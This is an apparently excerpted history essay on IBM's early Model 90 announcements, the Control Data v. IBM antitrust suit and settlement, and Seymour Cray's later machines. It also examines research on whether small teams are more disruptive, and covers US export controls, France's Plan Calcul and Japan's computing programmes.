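The first machine then arrived nine months late because of a circuit fault that engineers called the cracked stripe problem. Witnesses said nobody could have foreseen it, because it appeared only when enough components were working together in one machine. Nine months was not a long delay for this market, given Control Data's own record with the 6600 and the 6800.

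Other facts are less favourable to IBM. Paul Knaplund, who recommended which processors IBM should announce with System/360, thought in April 1964 that the Model 90 was not far enough along to announce. IBM announced two versions four months later. IBM's product-testing group did not support the announcements, because the design was too incomplete for the usual tests. An IBM witness said that engineers had to work out such a machine with its customers, so IBM had to announce its plans before there was anything to test. But IBM could have consulted the laboratories privately, as it had done with Los Alamos over Stretch.

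The managers were also thinking about how the announcement would look. After the Jenny Lake meeting, IBM's researchers had instructions to design a computer so far ahead that IBM would keep its prestige for three or four years "after announcement", rather than after the first delivery.

IBM probably meant to build the Model 90s, since it had worked towards them for three years and eventually shipped them. But it announced them earlier than its engineering justified, when its managers badly wanted to answer Control Data. Whether the early announcement was unlawful depended on what the managers believed about the delivery dates, and no court decided the question.

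### The suit of December 1968

Control Data sued IBM in the federal court in St Paul in December 1968, about a week after introducing the 7600. By Time's count, it accused IBM of 37 violations of the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies. It demanded three times its losses in damages and, as a last resort, IBM's dissolution. Norris did not want IBM to spoil the 7600's sales as well, and he had become convinced that the Justice Department would not act.

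One full page of the complaint was headed "Paper Machines and Phantom Computers". Reason's *IBM*, an April 1974 magazine article that takes IBM's side, summarises the page's two examples. In the mid-1960s IBM conceded that the 6600 was the fastest computer on the market and announced that it was developing a more powerful one, but it never sold many. In the early 1960s it had announced a scientific computer with spectacular specifications, then delayed it at least four times, halved its power and delivered fewer than a dozen.

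The earlier machine can only be Stretch, and the accusation does not fit it well. IBM promised Stretch to Los Alamos in 1956, the year before Control Data was founded, so it could not have invented the machine to harm Control Data. IBM also lost a great deal of money when Stretch fell short. It might still have used Stretch later to discourage buyers of the 1604, but Control Data had a stronger case over the Model 90s.

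IBM called Control Data a "spectacularly successful competitor" whose assets had grown from less than $1 million to $465 million in about ten years. IBM's economists later made the same argument using Control Data's computing revenue, which rose from $85 million in 1963 to $570 million in 1969. But Control Data raised more than $767 million from shares and long-term debt in those years and bought many other companies, so its growth is poor evidence about the 6600. A company can also lose sales to unfair competition while growing quickly.

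On 17 January 1969 the Justice Department filed its own suit against IBM after all, according to *IBM-CDC Antitrust Drama*, another online research file, by michalbrennek. *Time* had written that Control Data's case might at least stop IBM from announcing computers too early. But IBM announced the Model 195 in August 1969 and, according to the file, first delivered it in 1971.

### What the settlement was worth

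Lawyers for the two companies met secretly for a year in Manhattan and in Minnesota before they settled on Friday 12 January 1973. Time thought that both sides could claim victory. Control Data dropped its suit and received the following:

- **The Service Bureau Corporation.** This IBM subsidiary processed customers' data and sold time on its computers. Control Data paid about $16 million for it, and Wall Street analysts thought it was worth nearer $60 million.
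- **Legal fees.** IBM paid about $15 million.
- **Work from IBM.** IBM agreed to buy services from the bureau for five years. Reason adds about $30 million in research and development contracts, and free use of IBM's equipment at the bureau for six months.
- **Less competition.** IBM would stay out of the data services business in the United States for six years.

A press report reproduced on the web page *Magnetic Peripherals* gives most of these terms and puts the total cost to IBM at $80 million or more. The Computer History Museum values the cash and the services company together at over $600 million. These figures cannot both be right for 1973. The discount on the Service Bureau was worth about $44 million, and the legal fees bring the total to $59 million. Adding the full value of the research contracts brings it to $89 million, although Control Data had to do work for that money.

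Roughly $80 million is a better figure for the settlement than $600 million, for which the museum's page gives no breakdown. A $600 million settlement would have exceeded Control Data's entire computing revenue in 1969, and analysts would have had to be wrong about the Service Bureau by a factor of about ten. An explanation in the research file, given without a supporting document, is that somebody may have mistaken the damages Control Data claimed for the amount it received.

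The Service Bureau was probably worth more to Control Data than to IBM. The 1956 consent decree had required IBM to run it as an independent subsidiary that got no better terms than other customers, and Control Data was under no such restriction. Norris called the lawsuit "one of the best management decisions in our history". Some of the bureau's staff were unhappy that the agreement barred IBM from rehiring them for six years. Hagley Library's *Control Data Corporation v. IBM*, the catalogue entry for part of an archive of the case, records that a number of them tried to bring a class action against both companies.

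### The destroyed index

Control Data's lawyers had built a computerised index, with notes, to the enormous number of documents they obtained from IBM. The government's lawyers and other companies with cases against IBM had expected to use it. Under the settlement, each side agreed to destroy the material it had prepared for the litigation. Control Data's lawyers destroyed the index in Minnesota that weekend, with IBM's lawyers present for at least part of the time.

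In March 1972 David Edelstein, the judge in the government's case, had ordered both parties to preserve every document about electronic data processing. IBM's own lawyers had drafted the order. IBM argued that the index was the private work of another company's lawyers in another case. Edelstein (1973), in *United States v. International Business Machines Corp*, ruled that IBM had brought about the destruction and so had violated his order. He reasoned that if IBM thought the index was privileged, it should have let him look at it and decide, which was no longer possible.

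Edelstein imposed a light penalty. He refused the government's request that IBM pay to rebuild the index, because the rebuilt version might turn out to be privileged after all. He told IBM to give the court whatever it still held that would help reconstruct the index.

The destruction of the index, the explanation given in the research file, is only partly convincing as the reason for the lack of published stories about customers whom IBM persuaded to wait for a Model 91. The index was a guide to IBM's documents, and destroying it did not destroy the originals. The trial record also describes in detail what happened at Bettis and Knolls. But the index would have made other cases much easier to find, and the government's lawyers had to do that work again.

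### How the government's case ended

The government asked the court to break IBM up. The trial began in May 1975 and produced more than 104,000 pages of transcript. Harwood Kolsky recalls that the government's documents included his August 1963 warning that IBM was about to lose the weapons laboratories.

On 8 January 1982 William Baxter, who ran the department's antitrust division under President Reagan, dropped the case. US law allows a company to have a monopoly, but not to gain or keep one by unlawful means. Baxter thought it debatable whether IBM had a monopoly. He said the company had won its large market share "in an entirely legal way", and that the evidence of unlawful acts to keep it was "very, very weak". His decision was a prosecutor's judgement, not a verdict, and it covered many practices besides the Model 90 announcements. In 1995 the Justice Department itself argued that the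 dismissal had settled nothing about IBM's market power.

### What IBM misjudged

IBM was right that there was more money in ordinary computers than in the largest ones. Its managers had worried that if they lost the most advanced customers, they would lose ordinary ones too. One of them testified that when a prestigious customer solved a new problem on a computer, many others would follow its example. If that effect had been strong, IBM should have lost a good part of its market after 1964. But it still had almost three-quarters of the market in 1967, when it had only just delivered its first Model 91. IBM therefore lost little by leaving the largest machines to Control Data, compared with System/360's sales.

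IBM underestimated the demand for scientific computers. In August 1963 Vincent Learson wrote of a market for about 53 machines ten times as fast as the 7090. He thought even that market was large enough to make delay "a very serious crime", and Control Data went on to build almost twice as many machines.

CDC also competed with models further down IBM's range than Watson's memo suggested. In October 1964 an IBM manager complained that the Model 70 had a little less than half the performance of a 6600 for about the same rent. The following March another wrote that the smaller CDC 6400 was twice as fast as the Model 62 and substantially cheaper, and concluded, "It is accurate to say we are in trouble." IBM cut some prices in December 1964. In April 1965 it replaced the Models 60, 62 and 70 with the faster Models 65 and 75, before it had delivered any of the old ones. By the end of the year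 the industry analyst Withington rated the Model 65 as good value as anything on the market. IBM could correct mistakes in its main product line within a year, but its response at the top of the range took more than three years.

IBM was much worse at making specialised machines. In August 1965 it announced the Model 44, a System/360 computer that gave up some compatibility to do scientific work faster and more cheaply. It sold far fewer than IBM had forecast. In 1967 John Opel, an IBM vice president, asked, "Are we unable to plan, build, and market a specialized machine?" He wondered whether the way IBM sold its products was at fault. Its sales force was doing very well with one general-purpose family and had little reason to learn the needs of a few hundred laboratories.

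IBM's costly mistake was announcing the Model 90s so early, not building them. Their circuits exposed the cracked stripe problem early enough for IBM to fix it in the rest of System/360 before it had built most of those machines. IBM won 13 installations, but the announcements gave Control Data the strongest part of its lawsuit. The settlement cost IBM about $80 million, more than two-fifths of the gross profit that Control Data made on the 6600 in nine years, and kept IBM out of the American data services business until 1979.

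## Do small teams do better? Cray's later machines and research on team size, 1968 to 2026

Watson's memo described Seymour Cray's laboratory in August 1963, but Cray went on designing computers with small groups for another three decades. At Control Data, and later at his own firm, Cray Research, another group in the company was building a rival machine while he worked on his. His whole record is therefore a better test of the small-team claim than the 6600 alone.

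| Machine | Designer and team | Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC 7600 (1969) | Cray, about 35 people | A faster successor to the 6600 | Four to five times as fast as the 6600, with about half the sales |
| CDC 8600 (never delivered) | Cray until 1972, then colleagues in the same laboratory | About ten times a 7600 | Control Data cancelled it in 1974 |
| CDC STAR-100 (1974) | James Thornton, then Neil Lincoln, at Arden Hills | 100 million results a second | Met the goal on suitable programs, four years late; three sold |
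| Cray-1 (1976) | Cray, perhaps 20 people | The fastest computer in the world | Succeeded by a wide margin; about 80 sold |
| Cray X-MP (1982) | Steve Chen's group at Cray Research | A faster Cray-1 with more than one processor | A great commercial success |
| Cray-2 (1985) | Cray, at the same company | A new design with four processors | Slightly faster than the X-MP, with far fewer sales |
| Cray-3 (1993) | Cray, at a new company in Colorado | A cycle of two nanoseconds | One machine installed; bankruptcy in 1995 |

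### The 7600 and the 8600

Livermore received the first 7600 in January 1969. Its functional units were pipelined, meaning they could start a new operation before finishing earlier ones. Bell (2015), in *Supercomputers*, estimates that this and a shorter clock cycle made it more than five times as fast as the 6600. MacKenzie and Boelie Elzen, in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, put it at only four times. The weapons laboratories thought the extra speed was worth another $10 million and the trouble of changing their programs, but most universities that had bought a 6600 did not.

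For the 8600, Cray wanted about ten times the speed of a 7600. He planned four processors with an 8-nanosecond cycle, all sharing one memory. The processors had to exchange data quickly without delaying one another's access to memory, which proved very difficult. Cray also packed the components more tightly than before, and his engineers could not make the prototype reliable or keep it cool enough.

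In 1971 Control Data was short of money, partly because of its lawsuit against IBM, and told every division to cut its payroll by 10 per cent. Cray cut his own pay to the minimum wage. By 1972 he thought he had to start the design again. William Norris, who was also paying for the STAR-100, would not take that risk. According to MacKenzie, Norris had concluded that customers now wanted software and service more than extra speed. Cray resigned that year, remarking that building large computers was his hobby.

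The company can be blamed for giving the small team too little money and backing a competitor, but that may not fully explain this failure. The engineers who stayed had two more years, and Bill Bhend recalled in the Charles Babbage Institute discussion that he took over the design of the arithmetic circuits. The group had the same laboratory and many of the same people as the 7600 project, but it still could not get a complete machine to work.

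### Thornton's STAR-100

Thornton had done most of the detailed design of the 6600, so the STAR-100 shows what one of Cray's closest colleagues achieved in a more ordinary organisation. The machine used vector processing, in which a single instruction works on whole lists of numbers, such as adding a hundred numbers to another hundred. Livermore backed the project because many of its weapons calculations seemed to have this regular form.

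Thornton's group designed the STAR-100 at Control Data's site at Arden Hills, within reach of managers and customers. The National Security Agency persuaded the group to add special instructions for codebreaking, and managers wanted the machine to be the centre of a compatible family like System/360. It ended up with more than 200 instructions, compared with 64 on the 6600. MacKenzie also reports that for a long time nobody was clearly in charge and that the project became an "engineers' paradise", where everyone could add new ideas to the design, as had happened with IBM's Stretch. Thornton left to start his own company, and Neil Lincoln finally got the machine to Livermore in 1974.

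The STAR-100 reached 100 million results a second, but only on programs that consisted almost entirely of long vectors. Bell calls the design fatally flawed because it ignored Amdahl's law, named after the IBM designer Gene Amdahl. Under this law, the slowest part of a program limits how much a computer gains from speeding up the rest.

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds when it handles numbers one at a time, and vector instructions can do 90 per cent of the work 50 times as fast. The vector part then takes 1.8 seconds and the rest still takes 10, for a total of 11.8. Doubling the speed of the vector instructions reduces the total only to 10.9 seconds, while doubling the speed of the rest reduces it to 6.8. The STAR-100 handled numbers one at a time more slowly than the five-year-old 7600, so it ran many programs more slowly too.

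This comparison is the best evidence in Cray's record for the small-team claim, because an engineer who had succeeded in an isolated laboratory did much worse in the open part of the same company. But the descriptions of the STAR-100's trouble concern how many people could add requirements and how long it took to settle who was in charge. A small group that answered to several people might have had the same trouble.

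### The Cray-1

Cray founded Cray Research in 1972 with between $2 million and $3 million. According to MacKenzie, he put in $500,000 himself, and Control Data's finance subsidiary put in the same amount. He planned to build one machine at a time with a single team of perhaps 20 people. He thought there were about 50 possible customers, most of whom he already knew. If the company could charge three times what a machine cost to make, one sale would pay back the original investment.

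The Cray-1 took its central idea, vector processing, from the STAR-100. Cray adopted it in place of the 8600's four processors after studying what had gone wrong at Arden Hills. The STAR-100 read its vectors straight from memory and wrote the results back, which was fast once the data was flowing but slow to start. Cray added eight registers that each held 64 numbers, so a program could load a vector once and do several operations on it. He also made the Cray-1 extremely fast on ordinary instructions. Its cycle time was 12.5 nanoseconds, less than a third of the STAR-100's.

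Cray's small team benefited from the STAR-100, an experiment that a larger organisation had paid for. A fair comparison of the two budgets would count some of the STAR-100's cost as research for the Cray-1.

Cray Research had sold nothing when it went public in 1976 and raised $10 million. It lent its first machine to Los Alamos for a trial, and would not have survived if the trial had failed. The National Center for Atmospheric Research then agreed to buy a Cray-1 only if the company also supplied the system software, which Cray had expected customers to write, so the company had to hire programmers. It needed many more people to sell and support the computer than the twenty it took to design it.

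### Two groups in one company

While Cray worked on the Cray-2, Steve Chen led another group at Cray Research that was improving the Cray-1. Chen kept its basic design, so customers could keep their programs, but he shortened the clock cycle and joined two processors, and later four, to one memory. Cray preferred to begin each computer with what he called a clean sheet of paper. The Cray-2 took six years and was not compatible with the Cray-1. When it arrived in 1985, it was only a little faster than Chen's X-MP, and most of that gain came from its large, fast memory. It sold in much smaller numbers than the X-MP.

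Both groups worked for the same company and sold to the same customers. Cray had more independence than Chen because he had stopped running the company in 1980 to become a contractor. The difference in sales was therefore due more to compatibility and timing than to isolation.

Chen later left to found Supercomputer Systems with IBM's backing. The company had a famous designer, one goal and a rich sponsor, but Bell lists it among the period's abortive efforts.

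In 1989 Cray Research could not afford both the Cray-3, Cray's last project at the company, and the next machine in Chen's line. It again chose the more conventional design, and Cray took the Cray-3 to a new firm, Cray Computer Corporation, in Colorado Springs.

The Cray-3 used chips made of gallium arsenide. Time's *Fast and Smart* explained that electrons can travel up to ten times as fast through it as through silicon, but that it is harder and more expensive to work with. Cray had usually been cautious about parts. One of his sayings was "keep a decade behind", and he had built the Cray-1 from simple chips that other companies already made. For the Cray-3, his company had to develop its own. It installed one machine, at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in May 1993, and found no other buyer. By then machines built from mass-produced chips offered more computing for the money.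 Cray Computer Corporation filed for bankruptcy on 24 March 1995.

Cray's groups were small in every case, so their size cannot explain why some machines succeeded and others failed. The choice of parts explains more. The 6600 and the Cray-1 used fast parts that other manufacturers had just learned to make, while the 8600 and the Cray-3 could work only if Cray's own engineers solved a hard problem in packaging or chip-making. This pattern comes from only a few machines, and the market was also shrinking by the time of the Cray-3.

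### Why people remember the winners

Selection bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that were included because of how they turned out. People remember the team of 34 at Chippewa Falls because it beat IBM, but few outside the industry remember Supercomputer Systems or IBM's own attempt at a small, separate laboratory, ACS.

Suppose 100 small teams and 10 large ones try to build the fastest computer, and five of the small teams and three of the large ones succeed. The large teams were six times as likely to succeed, at 30 per cent against 5 per cent. But a historian who looks only at the successes will find that five of the eight came from small teams, and might conclude that small teams do better.

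Supercomputing had many such failures. By Bell's count, nearly 50 companies started up and failed in the decade from 1983 while trying to find a better design. At most two lasted long enough for another firm to buy them. Bell concludes that only Cray Research, IBM and three Japanese manufacturers were large enough to afford supercomputer development. Cray Research had also begun as a start-up with a single small team, and it was the one that succeeded.

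These failures do not prove that small teams are worse. Most of the companies started just as cheap processors were changing the market, which would have hurt firms of any size. Large organisations also fell short of their goals with the LARC, Stretch and ACS. To calculate a success rate, a historian would need a list of everyone who tried.

Funding small teams can make sense even if most of them fail. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, the sociologist James Evans advises funders to "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank", because most projects will fail. Suppose 20 small projects cost as much as one large one, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent, so the funder does better than with one large project that has a 30 per cent chance. But each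 small team still has a 95 per cent chance of failing, so a particular company can't infer from this that its own small team is likely to win.

### Brooks and the cost of talking

The best-known explanation of why large projects go wrong is Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks had worked on Stretch and helped to design IBM's System/360 computers, and the book draws on his experience managing the development of their main operating system, OS/360, in 1964 and 1965. More than a thousand people worked on OS/360 at its peak, and it took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. It was late and full of errors.

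Brooks's main point was that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without having to talk to one another. His rule, known as Brooks's law, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In his example, three people are supposed to finish a job in four months, but the first month's work takes them two. If the later estimates are right, nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only the other two do any of the planned work. The team must also divide the job into five parts instead of three, which wastes some finished work. At the end of the third month, more than seven person-months of work remain, and five people have one month to do it.

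Communication also takes more effort as a team grows. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 links between pairs of people. A team of 34 has 561 links, and a team of 1,000 has 499,500. The larger team has about 29 times as many people and 890 times as many links.

If each link between two people takes ten minutes a week, each person in the team of 34 spends five and a half hours a week keeping up with the other 33. In the team of 1,000, each person would need more than 166 of the week's 168 hours.

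Managers in real organisations divide the people into groups and the work into parts, so that most people only need to talk to their own group. If 1,000 people form 100 groups of ten, each group has 45 internal links, or 4,500 in all. If the 100 group leaders all have to coordinate with one another, that adds 4,950 links, for a total of 9,450. This is less than 2 per cent of the 499,500 links there would be if all 1,000 people talked to one another. Putting the groups into ten divisions, with leaders talking only within their division and the ten division heads talking to one another, cuts the total to 4,995.

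This saving depends on how well the boundaries between groups fit the work. A group can ignore the others only if somebody has already settled what each part will do and how the parts connect. IBM's laboratories could design different System/360 models without constant discussion because a single written definition set out how every model should behave. Likewise, Cray's engineers at Control Data needed to know how fast Fairchild's transistor switched and how much heat it gave off, but they did not need to attend Fairchild's meetings. When the boundaries are wrong, or keep changing, the groups have to start talking again. The STAR-100's designers faced this problem each time another customer or manager added a requirement.

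Brooks first thought that every programmer on OS/360 should see the documents for every part of the system. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that programmers work better if each sees only what they need to connect their part to the others. In the 1995 edition of the book, Brooks wrote that Parnas was right.

On OS/360, Brooks also had to choose between a small group and a large one to write the detailed specification. Ten designers said they would need ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. A manager with 150 programmers said his group could do it on time and would otherwise be idle. Brooks gave them the job. They finished three months late, as the designers had expected to, and he estimated that their inconsistent specification added a year to debugging.

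Brooks thought a small team would take too long to build a large system. He imagined ten excellent programmers who were seven times as productive as average ones, and gained another factor of seven because they had so few people to talk to. They would need 5,000 person-years / (10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years, to write OS/360, and by then nobody would want it. He proposed that a few people decide how the whole system should work and many people build it, which is also how Don Pagelkopf described computer design at Control Data. Brooks's argument explains why Cray's group could settle a design quickly, and why its four programmers could not supply all the software its customers needed.

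### Measuring disruption

A handful of computers cannot settle whether small teams do better in general, so researchers have tried to answer the question with very large collections of scientific papers. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (*Nature*, February 2019), Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They asked whether later work replaced earlier work or built on it.

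They used the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had introduced in 2017. For any one paper, the index is

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

- n_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list.
- n_j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of those works.
- n_k is the number that cite at least one of those works but not the paper itself.

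The index runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores close to 1 if later authors cite it and stop citing the works it drew on, and close to −1 if they always cite it together with those works. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it along with its references, and 120 cite only the references, the index is (60 − 20) / 200, or 0.2.

In an earlier draft, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), Wu, Wang and Evans explain how they applied this to software on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They treated project A as citing project B if one of A's main contributors had copied B's code while working on A.

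In all three collections, larger teams received slightly more citations but scored lower on disruption. Between teams of one and teams of fifty, disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software. A single author was as likely as a team of five to write one of the most-cited 5 per cent of papers, and 72 per cent more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5 per cent. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and others took longer to notice their work.

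The paper's explanation is that large teams need steady funding and success, so they refine ideas that already have an audience. The sociologist John Walsh adds in The Conversation's *Want disruptive research?* that a small team risks less money and fewer careers when it takes a chance.

Small teams may also suit different kinds of people or research than large ones. Wu and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes, and adjusted for subject matter. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained. But they found that small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. If size itself were the cause, these teams should have kept their advantage, unless applying for the grants had made them cautious.

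### The dispute over the index

The main criticism of the index is that it depends on the length of a paper's reference list. In the example above, suppose the new paper had three times as many references and later researchers had cited the same works. Some of the 60 papers counted as citing only the new paper would now share a reference with it, and many more papers would count towards n_k. The numbers might become 45, 35 and 320. D would then drop from 0.2 to 10 / 400, or 0.025, although the paper's influence on later work had not changed.

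*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) showed that longer reference lists distort comparisons between small and large teams. The average article in Nature had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Teams also grew over those decades, so the index would fall as teams got larger even if size had no effect. When Petersen and colleagues analysed 7.8 million articles, allowing for the number of references and citations, the disadvantage of larger teams became very small, and from eight co-authors upwards it turned into an advantage. They also objected that the original study mostly compared percentile ranks. Most papers score close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper a long way up or down the ranking.

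Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, defended the original result, which Wu had helped to produce. They pointed out that Petersen and his co-authors had counted only citations from a paper's first five years, while small teams' work often takes longer to attract attention. When Lin and colleagues ran the same calculations over ten years or more, small teams again did better. They got the same reversal from a single set of 676,831 papers from 2005, so differences in the papers' ages did not cause it.

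By then the answer seemed to depend on how researchers set up the calculation. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried 320 combinations of the choices the two sides had made, using about 108,000 papers from 2000 to 2005. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 of them. They then rejected combinations they thought they could not defend, such as those with a five-year limit or without a comparison of each author's own papers. Of the 60 that remained, 58 favoured small teams.

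The advantage was tiny, however. Going from two authors to seven lowered a paper's score by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation on average, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. The gap between a typical author and one who just made the most disruptive tenth was about 30 per cent of a standard deviation. Leibel and Bornmann concluded that small and large teams contribute about equally. Their figures fit Norris's remark to the financial analysts in 1961 that it mattered who the engineers were, not how many there were.

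Two studies from 2026 disagree. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) found, as a secondary result, that larger teams were less disruptive when it compared work by the same author in the same field. It used a version of the index without n_k, which removes part of the problem with long reference lists, but extra references can still move papers from n_i to n_j.

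Huang and Xie (2026) went much further in October, in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. Using 47 million papers, they first reproduced the original finding. Then they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of single authors, and recalculated the index. Larger teams now scored higher over every citation period they tried, from 2 to 30 years. This also weakens the defence by Lin and colleagues, because the result no longer depended on the length of the period.

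Deleting references changes the record artificially, so Huang and Xie also devised a new measure. It calculates the index separately for each of a paper's references and then takes the average, so a longer list no longer lowers the score automatically. The average score on this measure rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested the measure on six lists of recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize papers. When a listed paper and an ordinary paper are picked at random, the new measure ranks the listed one higher at least 94 per cent of the time. The old index did so between 26 and 79 per cent of the time, depending on the list.

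The test is impressive, but it may favour papers with many citations. Suppose a paper cites an earlier paper that 200 others also cite, and a tenth of the papers that cite the newer paper also cite the earlier one. If 1,000 papers cite the newer paper, its score for that reference is (900 − 100) / (900 + 100 + 100), or 0.73. If only ten do, its score is (9 − 1) / (9 + 1 + 199), or 0.04. Prize-winning papers usually have many citations, and both sides agree that large teams get more of them, so the new measure may partly show that large teams' papers are cited more. Huang and Xie say they have not shown that adding people to a team makes its work more disruptive.

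The original finding has therefore become much weaker since 2019. The methods that still favour small teams find a very small advantage, and the newest evidence favours large teams. None of these studies supports a large general advantage for small teams.

### What the studies count as a team

This research is also hard to apply to Cray's laboratory because it measures team size by the number of authors on a paper. Most of the differences The Conversation reports are among teams of one to ten people, and Huang and Xie put every paper with ten or more authors in one group. Cray's laboratory of 34 and IBM's Stretch project of 300 would both have counted as large.

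The pattern was also unreliable in computing from the start. Wu and colleagues found it in about 90 per cent of disciplines, but name engineering and computing among the exceptions. Researchers in those fields often publish at conferences, while the database covered only journals.

Thornton alone wrote the 1964 paper that described the 6600, and Robert Tomasulo alone wrote the 1967 paper on the Model 91's algorithm. Author counts would make each machine look like one person's work, although Thornton worked in a laboratory of about 34 people and Tomasulo for a company of well over 100,000.

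## Governments, rival nations and mass-produced chips, 1964 to 2022

The US government decided whether Control Data and IBM could sell their fastest computers abroad, and France was among the first allies affected. It had exploded its first atomic bomb in February 1960, and President de Gaulle wanted nuclear forces that NATO did not control. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), President Johnson's security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told departments to block sales that would significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of French nuclear weapons, or would identify the United States as a major supplier.

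### The 6600 that France could not buy

Late in 1964 Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, was considering two French computer orders. The French Atomic Energy Commission was interested in the CDC 6600 and IBM's fastest System/360 models. In his *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Rusk wrote that the main question was whether refusing the orders would slow the French programme enough to justify interfering with trade. *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013), a set of slides by a French historian of computing, dates Washington's refusal of an export licence to May 1965, although other accounts say 1966.

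In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US Treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, agreed on a compromise. The civil side of France's atomic energy commission received a 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM Model 91 in 1968, but the weapons side could have neither. The arrangement relied on the French to keep weapons calculations off their own commission's machines.

The refusal probably did little to delay the French hydrogen bomb. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) describes weapons designers who had an IBM Stretch but were stuck because they did not know how to arrange the bomb. In June 1965 the head of the fusion group wanted all the available computing power for a new program. Pierre Billaud, who directed the laboratory, thought the difficulty was conceptual and removed him. A colleague found the arrangement in April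 1967, and France tested the bomb on 24 August 1968. Billaud was defending his own decision in this account, and a computer three times as fast as Stretch might have shortened the search, but the designers succeeded without one.

American officials later came to a similar view. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, encouraged the French to ask for a CDC 7600 for weapons design, and they ordered one through Control Data's French affiliate. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt wrote to Kissinger in 1975 that IBM had protested because officials had always told it such sales were forbidden (*Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*). The following year Kissinger recommended an exception for the 7600 (*Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*). He thought a refusal might slow the French somewhat but would not stop them, and would annoy a government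 whose cooperation he wanted on other nuclear matters.

### What the Plan Calcul built

In 1966 de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a national computer industry. People often attribute it to the US refusal to export the 6600 to France, but it was also a response to General Electric taking control of Bull, the largest French computer maker, in 1964. A French substitute for the 6600 would not have made up for the loss of Bull to an American owner.

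The French government and its industrial partners set up the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique at the end of 1966. According to Mounier-Kuhn's slides, the company aimed to build a medium range of business computers, and its plan for a very large one was "très vague" (very vague). The next most powerful machine it planned, the P3, was meant to match IBM's System/360 Model 60, which IBM had already replaced.

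The historical article *Plan Calcul* (2022) uses the programme's archives to show that officials wanted to avoid an industry that depended on state orders. The state nevertheless became the company's funder, entrepreneur and customer. In 1975 the government decided to merge the company into Honeywell-Bull, which had an American partner.

The alarm therefore led France to spend poorly if its aim was to build a French 6600 or a company that could compete with IBM. But France kept some of the skills, and the programme created a public research institute for computing, now called Inria. The French weapons laboratory now uses a domestic supplier. CEA's *Defence computing facilities* lists its main machine since December 2021 as the EXA1, which came from Atos, the French firm that had bought Bull.

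### Japan's programmes and the American answers

Japan began two state computing programmes in the early 1980s, one to build supercomputers and the other, the Fifth Generation project, to build machines that would reason from facts and rules. The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 1983.

| Programme | What its planners promised | Approximate cost | What they delivered |
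|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese high-speed computing project, 1981–89 | A computer doing 10 billion floating-point operations a second | 23 billion yen budgeted, about $100 million | A demonstration machine with that peak speed, but no product |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Computers that could reason and converse, making up to a billion logical deductions a second | 54 billion yen, about $400 million | Prototypes with up to 512 processors, and software that few people used |
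| Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–93 | A self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles | $1 billion | A vehicle that followed roads slowly, parallel computers and some planning software |

The Fifth Generation project also shows that a small, isolated team can fail. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, started in 1982 with about 40 researchers on loan from Japan's electronics companies and a national laboratory. He wanted people under 35, and he put them in a separate institute in Tokyo. His group was about the size of Cray's at Chippewa Falls and had one goal and ten years of steady funding, but it did not change the industry.

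The project suffered most from its choice of technology. Its researchers designed special processors for logical deduction, while American companies kept improving general-purpose microprocessors, which are complete processors on a single chip. By the early 1990s an ordinary workstation could run the same kind of program about as well for much less money. In 1992 Japan's trade ministry offered the project's software to anyone for free.

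Japan's electronics companies did much better with supercomputers that they developed largely themselves. Fujitsu and Hitachi announced vector machines in 1982, and NEC's SX-2 of 1985 had a peak speed above a gigaFLOPS. The Fujitsu and Hitachi machines could run programs written for IBM's mainframes, compatibility that Gene Amdahl had wanted for IBM's own supercomputer. The company Amdahl had founded sold Fujitsu's machines in the United States.

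Many Americans saw the state programmes and the companies' machines as a single threat. In 1983 Control Data set up a subsidiary, ETA Systems, to build a computer that could reach 10 gigaFLOPS, the same target as the Japanese project. It closed the subsidiary in April 1989. William Norris also persuaded rival American companies to fund research jointly. Their consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, opened in Texas, and Congress relaxed antitrust law in 1984 to protect such ventures. IBM did not join, and the consortium produced few products that sold.

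DARPA's managers had promised Congress specific military machines by set dates, because these were easier to defend than research on general methods. But the machines depended on advances in vision, speech and reasoning that nobody could schedule. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz, who had helped write a system for sharing a 6600 at New York University, took over the DARPA office that ran most of the programme. He sharply cut AI funding and favoured parallel computers. Some of those computers helped change the industry, though most of their makers went out of business.

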